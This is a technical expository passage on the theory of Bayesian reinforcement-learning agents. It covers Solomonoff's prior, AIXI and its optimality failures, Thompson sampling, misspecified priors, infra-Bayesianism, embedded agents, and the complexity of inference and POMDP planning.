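If hypothesis h is true, the agent's total loss exceeds that of an agent that knew h from the start by at most log₂ [1/Pr(h)] bits, where Pr(h) is the prior probability of h. With 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, the excess is at most 10 bits, however many predictions the agent makes.

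The bound also limits how many mistakes the agent can make. Suppose the true hypothesis determines every bit of a sequence, and the agent always predicts the bit it considers more probable. When it is wrong, it had given the correct bit a probability of at most 0.5, so each mistake adds at least 1 bit of surprise. With 1,024 hypotheses that start with equal probability, it can make at most 10 mistakes.

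The bound on mistakes is weaker when outcomes involve chance. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make 1,000 mistakes on average, Leike's general bound allows the agent about 250 more. The bound is this high mainly because the true probabilities may be close to 0.5, where a small error in belief can change the prediction. If they always differ from 0.5 by at least 0.1, the agent makes at most 69 extra mistakes on average.

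### Solomonoff's universal prior

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every hypothesis a computer can represent. It gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), with the sum over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. This is the probability that a universal computer will print x if coin tosses supply its program. Short programs count for more, but no program that fits the data ever drops out.

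One can also write this prior as a list of hypotheses in which each hypothesis h has a weight of about 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The excess loss is therefore at most about K(h) bits. If a 100-bit program generates a sequence of bits, the agent will make at most 100 mistakes in predicting it, however long the sequence continues.

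K(h), the length of the shortest program for h, depends on the programming language. If a 5,000-bit translator lets computer A run computer B's programs, switching from B to A raises K(h) by at most 5,000 bits for every h. This is the invariance theorem. The constant does not grow with the data, so the excess loss per prediction tends to zero in any language. But the constant can be large enough to make the bound useless for any practical number of predictions, and Leike notes that no finite-time guarantee is independent of the language.

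### From prediction to action

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea to agents that act. Each hypothesis is now an environment, which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any sequence of actions. AIXI is the agent that follows the policy with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−K(h)) V(h), with the sum over all computable environments h,

where V(h) is the discounted reward that the policy would earn in h. In what follows, V is on a scale from 0 to 1, on which a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a universal prior, and no machine can compute it exactly.

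The guarantee for prediction still holds for everything that AIXI observes, but not for what it would have observed if it had acted differently. The online shop that never suggested its new product could predict sales of the familiar one perfectly and still lose 500 sales. An agent with low logarithmic loss predicts the results of its own policy well, but another policy might be much better.

The loss can also be permanent. In an example that Leike takes from Hutter, an agent faces two buttons. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and nothing indicates which is which. After the first press, no action can change the reward.

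| Policy | Regret after 1,000 steps if left is good | Regret if right is good |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | 0 | 1,000 |
| Press right | 1,000 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 500 on average | 500 on average |

The agent needs only 1 bit to know which button is good. It gets that bit from its first press and predicts perfectly from then on. No policy can keep regret low in both worlds, so there is no equivalent here of the regret bounds for bandits, where an agent can always switch to another option. A warning label could help, but only if the agent's prior already connects labels with what buttons do.

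### Why AIXI can stop exploring too soon

Even without a trap, AIXI may never become optimal. Laurent Orseau proved this for every prior that gives some weight to each computable environment. Leike's version of the proof can be illustrated with a robot that either works, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or explores a tunnel. In its actual world, the tunnel is a dead end with no reward. Each trip also takes longer than the last, so a later trip uses up nearly all the future reward that still counts in the robot's decisions.

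1. Suppose the robot never stops making trips. Each time it enters the tunnel, the true value of its policy is close to zero.
2. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy becomes accurate in the long run, so its estimate at these moments must also approach zero.
3. The evidence never counts against the actual world, so the robot always gives it at least its prior weight, say 0.001. In that world, working is worth 0.5. By the robot's own estimate, its best plan is therefore always worth at least 0.0005, which contradicts step 2.

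The robot must eventually stop entering the tunnel. A second world could be identical up to that moment, but with a tunnel that leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The robot has the same history in both worlds, so it keeps working for 0.5 and never discovers the larger reward. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

A Bayesian can reply that the robot is behaving sensibly, because it considers such a change improbable and checking for it would use up most of the reward it still expects. The proof shows that AIXI falls short in some environments, but not that its choices are unreasonable given what it knows.

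### Dogmatic priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some universal priors have much worse effects. A dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, such as always choosing the first option. Each environment gets a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. In the version of the proof in Leike's thesis, the dogmatic prior shifts most of the weight, say 99%, to these copies.

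1. While the agent follows the policy, the copies and the originals make the same predictions. No observation can change the balance of 99% to 1%.
2. If the agent does anything else, it expects nothing with a probability of 99%. Even if the remaining 1% brings the highest possible reward, departing from the policy is worth at most 0.01.
3. The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it.

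Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right. It will keep earning an average of 1/3 per bit, although it could earn 1/2 by guessing at random.

The same prior would do little harm to an agent that only predicts. Every environment keeps at least 1% of its original weight, so the excess loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A predictor receives the evidence that corrects its prior without having to look for it. AIXI has no invariance theorem because a dogmatic agent can get that evidence only by taking the action it expects to go badly.

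Leike and Hutter also construct a prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program begins with a random key of m bits, which scrambles the agent's actions before the environment responds to them. Every scrambled sequence is equally probable whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same value. They acknowledge that this prior is unnatural, because it allows no program of m bits or fewer.

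These results also weaken the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure by definition. But this holds only if the test uses the same prior as the agent. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get almost the lowest possible score when the test uses a different universal prior.

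Requiring only that no other policy dominates the agent's, as in Wald's theorem, does not help either. If all computable environments are possible, no policy is dominated, because for any rival that chooses differently at some point, some environment rewards the original choice with 1 forever and the rival's choice with 0.

Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes such priors. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, but his calculation had no solution. Requiring short translators to and from a standard computer might not exclude the dogmatic computer in the example, because a translator of about 7 bits is enough to run the standard computer's programs on it, and translating in the other direction takes little more than a description of the policy. Someone would also have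 to choose the standard computer.

Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal in the limit if its prior covers Markov decision processes in which the agent can reach any state from any other, and if the agent looks further ahead as time passes. Exploration then takes up a shrinking share of the future the agent cares about. If the agent always looks the same distance ahead, a dogmatic prior can trap it even in these environments.

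### What Thompson sampling guarantees

Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a world drawn at random from its belief, avoids the good enough effect. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) studies a version in which the agent follows the best policy for the drawn world for a whole effective horizon before drawing again. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a small fraction of the discounted reward remains, and this fraction must shrink to zero over time. With a discount factor of 0.95, for instance, 99% of the discounted reward falls within the next 90 steps.

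The robot at the tunnel would occasionally sample an environment in which the tunnel is worth exploring, and would then commit to a full trip. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and that of the best policy tends to zero if the agent's list of environments is countable and includes the true one. In some environments the agent still makes infinitely many bad decisions, though they become rarer.

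A small gap in value does not guarantee low regret, because the value of the best policy is calculated from the agent's present position, which may be bad. If an agent has pressed a button that leaves it unable to improve its reward, all its policies are equally good, so it counts as optimal from then on. Leike and colleagues therefore add a condition called recoverability, which requires that the value an agent loses by having followed even the worst policy so far, instead of the best, tends to zero over time. Under this condition and some assumptions about discounting, if the gap in value tends to zero, so does the average regret per step.

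The two-button example does not meet this condition. An agent that must become optimal in every environment has to test every possible trap, since any of them might contain something valuable. Leike and colleagues conclude that in general an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to become optimal in the limit. For a robot that can break, failing to become optimal may be better.

Optimality in the limit also implies nothing about an agent's first million steps. In a bandit example from Leike's thesis, a safe option gives a reward slightly below 1, and one of n other options gives a reward of 1, but the agent doesn't know which. With n = 100 and a safe reward of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal policy for 100 steps takes the safe option every time and collects 1 less in total than it would by always choosing the best option. Thompson sampling searches for the best option and collects about 50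 less.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. It normally behaves like AIXI, but seeks information for a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn enough. Its average shortfall also tends to zero if the effective horizon grows slowly enough. Like Thompson sampling, it has no protection against traps.

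### When the prior leaves out the truth

All these guarantees assume that the true environment is on the agent's list. If the prior gives it a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability.

The inequality behind the guarantee for prediction still holds, because its proof did not assume that h was true. The agent's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h on its list by at most log₂ [1/Pr(h)] bits, whatever it observes. But even the best hypothesis on the list may predict badly.

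Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 60% of the time, or 90%. Each toss raises the log odds in favour of 60% by an average of 0.737 − 0.029 = 0.708 bit, the difference between the two hypotheses' KL divergences from the truth. After ten tosses, the odds have typically grown by a factor of more than 100. In general, if observations are independent and the agent considers finitely many hypotheses, its belief settles on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here the agent becomes certain of 60%, and continues to lose an average of 0.029 bit per toss compared with an agent that knows the coin is fair.

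If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent's belief may never settle. Suppose the agent considers only two chances of heads for the fair coin, 40% and 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 10,000 tosses, that difference is typically around 100. There is about an 86% chance that the agent is then more than 99.9% sure of one of the two false hypotheses, and later tosses can make it equally sure of the other.

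The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence is also not always the most useful. A bet on the fair coin that costs 0.48 and pays 1 for heads earns 0.02 on average. An agent that considers only 45% and 60% as the probability of heads will settle on 45%, which is closer to the truth, and refuse the bet forever. It would have accepted the bet if it had settled on 60%.

With many hypotheses, the belief can fail to settle on the one closest to the truth. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed this in 2017 with simulated regression problems, in which the task is to predict a number y from a number x. In one problem, the true curve was a flat line at zero. About half the data points lay exactly on this line, at x = 0, and the rest had random noise. The models wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. Although the flat line was among the candidates, Bayesian updating favoured complicated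 polynomials that followed the noise.

This is possible because a mixture can predict better than any of its parts. An average over many bad curves can imitate the uneven noise, which no single curve in the models could represent, so the mixture has a low logarithmic loss even though most of its weight is on bad curves. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power below 1, so that the agent learns more slowly from each data point. They choose the power by how well the resulting beliefs predict. This worked well in their simulations, but it means giving up the usual form of Bayes' theorem when the model is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with strong Bayesianism.

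### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent may be able to describe part of its world accurately even if it has no correct description of the whole. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set.

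For the fair coin, one such hypothesis is that the probability of heads lies between 40% and 60% and may change from toss to toss. This hypothesis is true, unlike the earlier hypotheses of exactly 40% and exactly 60%. If a bet costs 0.30 and pays 1 for heads, an agent that plans for the worst case can count on earning at least 0.10 on average. It will refuse the bet that costs 0.48, even though that bet is slightly favourable, because in the worst case it would lose 0.08 on average.

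A hypothesis can also leave some questions completely open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes models that predict only what follows a recommended action and allow anything to happen after any other action. Such a model can be correct even if the rest of the environment is too complex for the agent to represent.

The agent still has to learn which credal set is correct. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that an agent can do this in a class of bandit problems, with regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains, this regret compares the agent's reward with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is an easier standard than the best policy in hindsight. An agent that always earned the guaranteed 0.10 would have no regret in this sense, even if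 the coin had been more favourable.

The 2024 paper left open when such a method can run efficiently and how to extend it from bandits to full reinforcement learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that such agents have an advantage in the worst case. They plan for that case, so it also matters how much they lose in ordinary ones. Infra-Bayesianism does not remove traps either. If an agent's hypothesis allows either button to be the bad one, the most it can guarantee itself is half the reward, by tossing a coin.

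Some of AIXI's hypotheses are incomplete in a similar way, because they predict a finite history and nothing after it. Leike and Hutter mention that one can read the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets the designer decide how much such a history is worth, and replaces the sum of rewards with a more general utility. It proves that a best policy exists if the utility is continuous, meaning roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to it.

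### Agents that are part of their world

An agent's prior must leave something out if the agent is part of the world it is trying to model. Suppose the world consists of the agent's 10-bit memory and one lamp that is either on or off. The world has 2,048 possible states, but the memory has only 1,024, so the agent cannot have a separate memory state for each state of the world. This does no harm if the agent can ignore the differences it leaves out, but it cannot check this against a complete model.

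AIXI's hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside the environment, so it cannot represent a world in which an event damages the computer that chooses those actions, though it can represent one in which an action ends all reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state several such criticisms precisely and prove that the failures occur. They focus on Joint AIXI, a variant that uses one universal distribution to predict both its observations and its own actions.

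One possible repair is joint AIXI, which treats the agent's actions as events in the world. But AIXI's choices are not computable, so the true combined history of actions and observations may not be among its hypotheses, in which case the guarantee for prediction no longer applies. Cole Wyeth is more optimistic about the AIXI approach in general. In his online essay series *AIXI Agent foundations*, he expects that researchers can repair many of AIXI's alleged failures within the same theory, or that some will not arise in practice, but research has not yet established this.

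The same difficulty arises when several agents share a world. An AIXI agent considers only computable environments, but the presence of another AIXI agent makes its environment incomputable. Game theorists say that a prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to the way the other players actually behave. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a theory of learning among several agents and recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to overcome bad priors.

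Leike's thesis constructs a class of environments that contains the agents who reason about it. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether the probability that a program produces a given output is above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. If all the agents use Thompson sampling over this class, they converge to a state in which none could gain more than a little by changing its policy alone.

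*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that such an oracle exists for programs with any finite set of possible outputs. The oracle is limit-computable, which means a machine can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but there may be no way to tell how close the latest guess is.

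## Why computing the best policy is hard

Even an agent with the right model and a good prior still has to compute its belief and its best policy. Leike calls the search for the best policy in a known environment planning, as opposed to learning. In planning, the best policy is well defined, and the difficulty is to find it with limited computation. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the computation they require grows with their size:

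- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
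- EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

A problem is hard for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for that class. Most researchers believe that NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved this.

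### Computing the belief

Updating the belief is easy when there are few possible world states. With S states, it takes about S² multiplications, one for each pair of old and new states. But a world with 20 on-off switches has about a million states, so an update can take about a trillion multiplications, and each extra switch quadruples that number.

A Bayesian network describes such a world more compactly. It has a node for each feature of the world and gives the probability of each value of that feature, given the values of a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. To see why, suppose that each variable in a logical formula is a fair coin, and that further nodes work out whether the formula is true. For example,

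(x or y) and (not x or not y)

is true for two of the four combinations of x and y, so its probability is 0.5. A formula's probability is above zero exactly when some combination of values makes it true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the best-known NP-complete problem.

A rough estimate of this probability is easy to get by tossing the coins 10,000 times and counting. But an agent needs probabilities given its observations, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating these is NP-hard. A small addition to the example shows the difficulty:

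1. Add another coin, z, and ten spare coins.
2. Suppose the agent learns only that one of two statements is true: "z is heads and the formula is true" or "z is tails and every other coin is heads".
3. If no combination makes the formula true, z must be tails.
4. If at least one combination does, the spare coins can land in any of 1,024 ways when z is heads, but in only one way when z is tails. The probability that z is heads is then at least 1,024/1,025, or 0.999.

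An estimate of this probability accurate to within 0.49 would therefore show whether the formula can be true. Tossing the coins no longer helps, because almost every toss contradicts the agent's observation. With 50 variables, that observation may have a probability of only 1 in 2⁶¹.

Thompson sampling only requires an agent to draw samples from its belief, not to calculate probabilities, but sampling is also hard in the example because a single sample of z would almost always reveal whether the formula can be true. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that some distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to calculate.

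### Planning with a visible or a hidden state

If the agent always sees the state, it can find the best policy in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. For each state, it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state, which it has already calculated. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, this takes about 20 × 5 × 20 × 10 = 20,000 multiplications, and each further step adds only 2,000.

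If part of the state is hidden, the best action can depend on the whole history. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two sounds, a ten-step plan must specify an action for each of 1,023 possible sequences of sounds, including the empty one. There are 3¹⁰²³ such plans, a number with 489 digits. The tiger problem is still easy because many of those sequences lead to the same belief, but in other problems every history may lead to a different belief.

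A computer can go through the histories one at a time and store only the current one and a few running totals. Planning for a fixed number of steps is therefore in PSPACE, although this method takes exponential time. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is also PSPACE-hard. These results count the number of steps as part of the problem's size.

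### How a formula becomes a planning problem

The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas, which ask questions such as this: is there a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes all the clauses in a list true? Deciding such questions is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Take these four clauses:

| Clause | What makes it true whatever y is |
|---|---|
| y or z | z true |
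| not y or not z | z false |
| x or z | x true |
| not x or not z | x false |

A simplified version of the proof turns the question into a game for one agent:

1. The world picks one of the clauses at random and hides its choice.
2. The agent chooses whether x is true or false.
3. A coin toss decides y, and the agent sees the result.
4. The agent chooses z.
5. The agent earns 1 if the hidden clause is true, and 0 otherwise.

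Suppose the list contains only the top three clauses. The agent can set x to true and then set z to the opposite of y. All three clauses are then true however the coin lands, so the agent always earns 1.

The fourth clause makes this impossible. If x is true, that clause requires z to be false, but "y or z" requires z to be true when y is false. If x is false, "x or z" requires z to be true, but "not y or not z" requires z to be false when y is true. So at least one result of the coin toss leaves a clause false. The world has picked that clause with probability 1/4, so the agent fails with probability at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and its best plan earns 7/8 on average.

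The agent cannot see which clause the world has picked. If it could, it would earn 1 every time by making the choice in the right-hand column. Instead, its values for x and z have to work for all four clauses at once. The best plan earns 1 on average exactly when the answer to the question is yes, so any method that finds the best plan can also answer the question.

The game has few states even when the formula is long. Each state records which clause is hidden, which variable comes next, whether the clause is already true and how the last coin landed. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses therefore produces a game with only a few hundred thousand states, although its variables have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values.

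If the agent chooses every variable itself, there are no coin tosses to observe, and a plan is just a list of values. The question is then whether any combination of values makes the formula true. From this, *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that planning without any observations is NP-complete.

The paper also shows that even if a designer could spend unlimited time computing in advance, there is probably no way in general to carry out the best policy with polynomial memory and polynomial time per decision. For example, a supercomputer probably could not compress every best policy into a program that a small robot could run.

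One weakness of this proof is that the best plan for a false formula can do almost as well as the best plan for a true one. With 40 coin tosses and 100 clauses, the best plan for a false formula might fail only once in 10¹⁴ games, and few designers would care. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that the 1987 result rules out only extremely precise planning, but that later proofs extend it to plans within a constant distance of the best reward. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that a designer must choose between efficient computation and a guarantee of getting that close to the best reward, unless some complexity classes are equal.

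### Planning without a time limit

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that planning is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. With discounted rewards, for example, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy earns at least a given amount.

One reason is that a belief can store an unlimited amount of information, even in a world with only two states. Suppose an agent cannot see a lamp but knows that it is off at first. Button A switches the lamp off with probability 0.5 if it is on, and button B switches it on with probability 0.5 if it is off. If the agent presses B, B and A, its belief that the lamp is on goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, and the digits after the point list the presses from the latest to the earliest, with 0 for A and 1 for B. Some proofs that planning is undecidable use such encodings to build any computation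 into a planning problem. They rely on the fact that no algorithm can decide in general whether a computation will ever finish.

For discounted rewards, the result rules out only exact answers. If γ = 0.95 and each reward is between 0 and 1, everything after step 149 adds less than 0.01 to the total, so the agent can plan for 149 steps and ignore the rest. There is no such cut-off if the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. No algorithm can even approximate the best long-run average in every POMDP, as Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*.

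### Planning while learning

When the unknown features of a world are part of the hidden state, Bayes-optimal learning is a planning problem over beliefs, even if the agent can see everything else. The agent has to consider what it might learn from each action, what it would do next with that knowledge, and so on until the last step.

In a bandit problem with two options, each of which either succeeds or fails, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible histories after 100 trials. If the agent's prior treats the options as independent, its belief depends only on the number of successes and failures of each, which leaves 176,851 possible beliefs. A computer can handle that many, but with ten options there are about 5 × 10²¹. In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that when options are independent and rewards are discounted, the best policy is to calculate an index for each option separately and always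 choose the option with the highest index.

No similar shortcut is known for Markov decision processes in general. With 20 states and 5 actions, each step has 100 possible combinations of action and next state, so ten steps have 10²⁰ possible histories.

A small change to the clause game shows that learning can be hard even when every possible world is simple. Suppose the game ends with a reward of 1 as soon as the hidden clause becomes true. Each clause then defines a small, fully visible world that is easy to plan in, and the agent is uncertain only about which world it is in. The best plan still earns 1 on average exactly when the formula is true, so Bayes-optimal learning is PSPACE-hard even for a short list of easy worlds. Judging policies by their worst case instead of averaging over a prior does not make the problem easy. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment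 POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that it is PSPACE-complete to find the policy with the best reward in the worst of several fully visible worlds.

### AIXI and AIXItl

AIXI, which is Bayes-optimal under a universal prior over all computable environments, is even harder to compute. To estimate the probability that the universal prior gives some data, a computer can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each program that prints the data. The total rises towards the true probability, but we cannot tell how much is missing at any point, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print the data later.

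Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's policy is not even limit-computable, so no machine can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on it. The difficulty is in comparing actions that are equally good or nearly so. If a machine keeps improving its estimates of two equal values, the order of the estimates may keep changing forever, and the machine's choice may change with it. If the machine may choose any action whose value is within ε of the best, it can keep its current choice until another action appears better by more than ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, it stops switching. So for every ε above zero, some limit-computable agent comes within ε of AIXI. This agent is still not practical, because its choice may take arbitrarily long to settle.

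Hutter also proposed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn.

1. Before it starts acting, AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a fixed length for ones that show that a program never overestimates its reward.
2. It keeps the programs of at most l bits that have such a proof.
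3. At each decision, it runs all of these programs for up to t steps and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

By this standard, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits that has a short enough proof. The comparison excludes programs without such a proof, even good ones. Each decision takes time of order t · 2ˡ, and the search for proofs also takes time exponential in their length. If l is 100 bits, about the size of a 12-letter word stored as text, and t is a billion steps, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 trillion years for one decision. AIXItl shows that a computable version of AIXI can exist, but it is too slow to use in practice.

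### Problems with more structure

The usual reply to hardness results is that they concern the worst case. In the clause game, for instance, the agent's observations reveal nothing about the clause, while real sensors usually reveal something about the hidden state. Many practical planners also exploit the fact that an agent may reach only a small part of the belief space.

One of these is point-based value iteration, which Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun introduced in 2003. The expected reward of a fixed plan is an average over the world states, weighted by the belief, so in a problem with two states each plan is a straight line on a graph of reward against belief. The best plan at any belief is the highest line there. The tiger problem has 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. An exact planner can discard every line that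 is never the highest, but in some problems too many remain. Point-based value iteration picks a set of beliefs that the agent is likely to reach and keeps only the highest line at each, so with 100 beliefs it stores at most 100 lines.

A planner that uses a finite set of beliefs has a small error if every belief the agent meets is close to one in the set. But a set that comes close to every possible belief grows quickly with the number of states. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, the set has 11 beliefs for two states, 66 for three, and about 20 million for twenty. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) states that planners of this type lack either a guarantee of accuracy or a guarantee of taking less than exponential time.

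Golowich and colleagues give both guarantees for POMDPs whose observations are informative enough. Let Pr(o ∣ b) be the probability of observation o when the world state has distribution b. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for every two distributions b and b′,

Σ |Pr(o ∣ b) − Pr(o ∣ b′)| ≥ γ Σ |b(w) − b′(w)|,

where the sum on the left is over all observations and the sum on the right over all world states. Here γ measures the quality of the sensor and has nothing to do with discounting. Noise always makes the left-hand side smaller than or equal to the sum on the right, and the condition limits how much smaller. For listening in the tiger problem, γ = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. A sensor that shows the true state half the time, and a random state otherwise, has γ = 0.5.

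If γ is above zero, an agent that starts with the wrong belief soon corrects it. Golowich and colleagues prove that after t steps, the expected difference between a belief that started out uniform and the correct one is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ, where S is the number of states. With two states and γ = 0.7, this falls below 0.01 after 20 steps. The agent can therefore plan using only its recent actions and observations. The time this takes is at most

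H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

for H steps, A actions and O possible observations, where C is a constant and ε is the reward the agent may lose compared with the best policy.

This bound is quasi-polynomial, so its exponent grows only as fast as a logarithm of the problem size, or a power of that logarithm. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial bound is 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ for an exponential one. This is a large theoretical improvement but still far from practical, since even 3 actions and 2 observations give about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible histories of 20 steps. Golowich and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better in general if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely held assumption is that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time.

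The condition can fail even if every state has a different distribution of observations. Suppose a building has four rooms, in its north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west corners. In each room, a robot sees one of two signs with equal probability, such as "north" or "east" in the north-east room. No two rooms have the same pair of signs. But if the robot is equally likely to be in the north-east or south-west room, it has a 0.25 probability of seeing each of the four signs. The same is true if it is equally likely to be in the north-west or south-east room. These two beliefs have no rooms in common, yet they predict the same observations, so γ = 0. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard when the observations distinguish only between pairs of states.

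Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition that the building does meet. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. A robot that sees "north" can guess one of the two northern rooms at random. If it does the same for the other signs, it guesses right half the time in every room, so ρ = 0.5.

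The probability that at least one of ten such guesses is right is 99.9%. If the agent knew when it last guessed right, it could work out its belief from what had happened since. It doesn't, so the algorithm keeps a probability for each possible time. This summary is compact even when the exact belief depends on the whole history. For any fixed ρ, planning again takes quasi-polynomial time. Finding the best ρ for a sensor takes polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard.

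Decodability still requires a detailed sensor. With O possible observations and S states, ρ cannot exceed O/S, because each observation allows only one guess of the state. A robot with 1,000 hidden states and ten possible readings has a ρ of at most 0.01. Since the exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ, the guarantee is of little use for such a robot.

These algorithms also find only near-optimal policies. Bovy and colleagues prove that computing the best achievable reward exactly remains PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time. Over ten steps, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never seeing the state, and finding an exactly optimal policy requires solving the original hard problem for that case. A near-optimal policy can ignore such an unlikely case. If the agent gets no observation at all when it doesn't see the state, exact planning is only NP-complete,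 because the plan between two sightings is a list of actions.

Occasional sightings of the state also help when there is no time limit. In a general POMDP, no algorithm can decide whether an agent can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) shows that an algorithm can decide this in exponential time if the agent always has some chance of seeing the true state. Under the same condition, Asadi and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm that approximates the best long-run average reward. Their example is a system whose sensors report either the exact value or nothing. They also prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, even if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the answer may be wrong by any fixed amount below 0.5. Unlike the results for NP and PSPACE, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption, because P and EXPTIME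 are known to be different.

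## Information that an agent has but cannot use

An agent that knows the rules of chess has all the information it needs to play perfectly. The rules determine the value of every position, so given the rules, that value has zero entropy and no further data can carry information about it. Yet the program AlphaZero started with only the rules and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, even though in Shannon's sense it learned almost nothing from those games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, while the trained network takes up megabytes.

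A similar problem arises with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If a 128-bit seed produces a million-bit string, the string's entropy is at most 128 bits. An observer with unlimited time could run the generator on every possible seed, would almost certainly find only one whose output matches the first 200 bits, and could then predict the other 999,800 bits without error. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ seeds per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. For an observer with far less time, each new bit has an average surprise of almost exactly 1 bit.

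Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Modern cryptography also depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

### Logical omniscience

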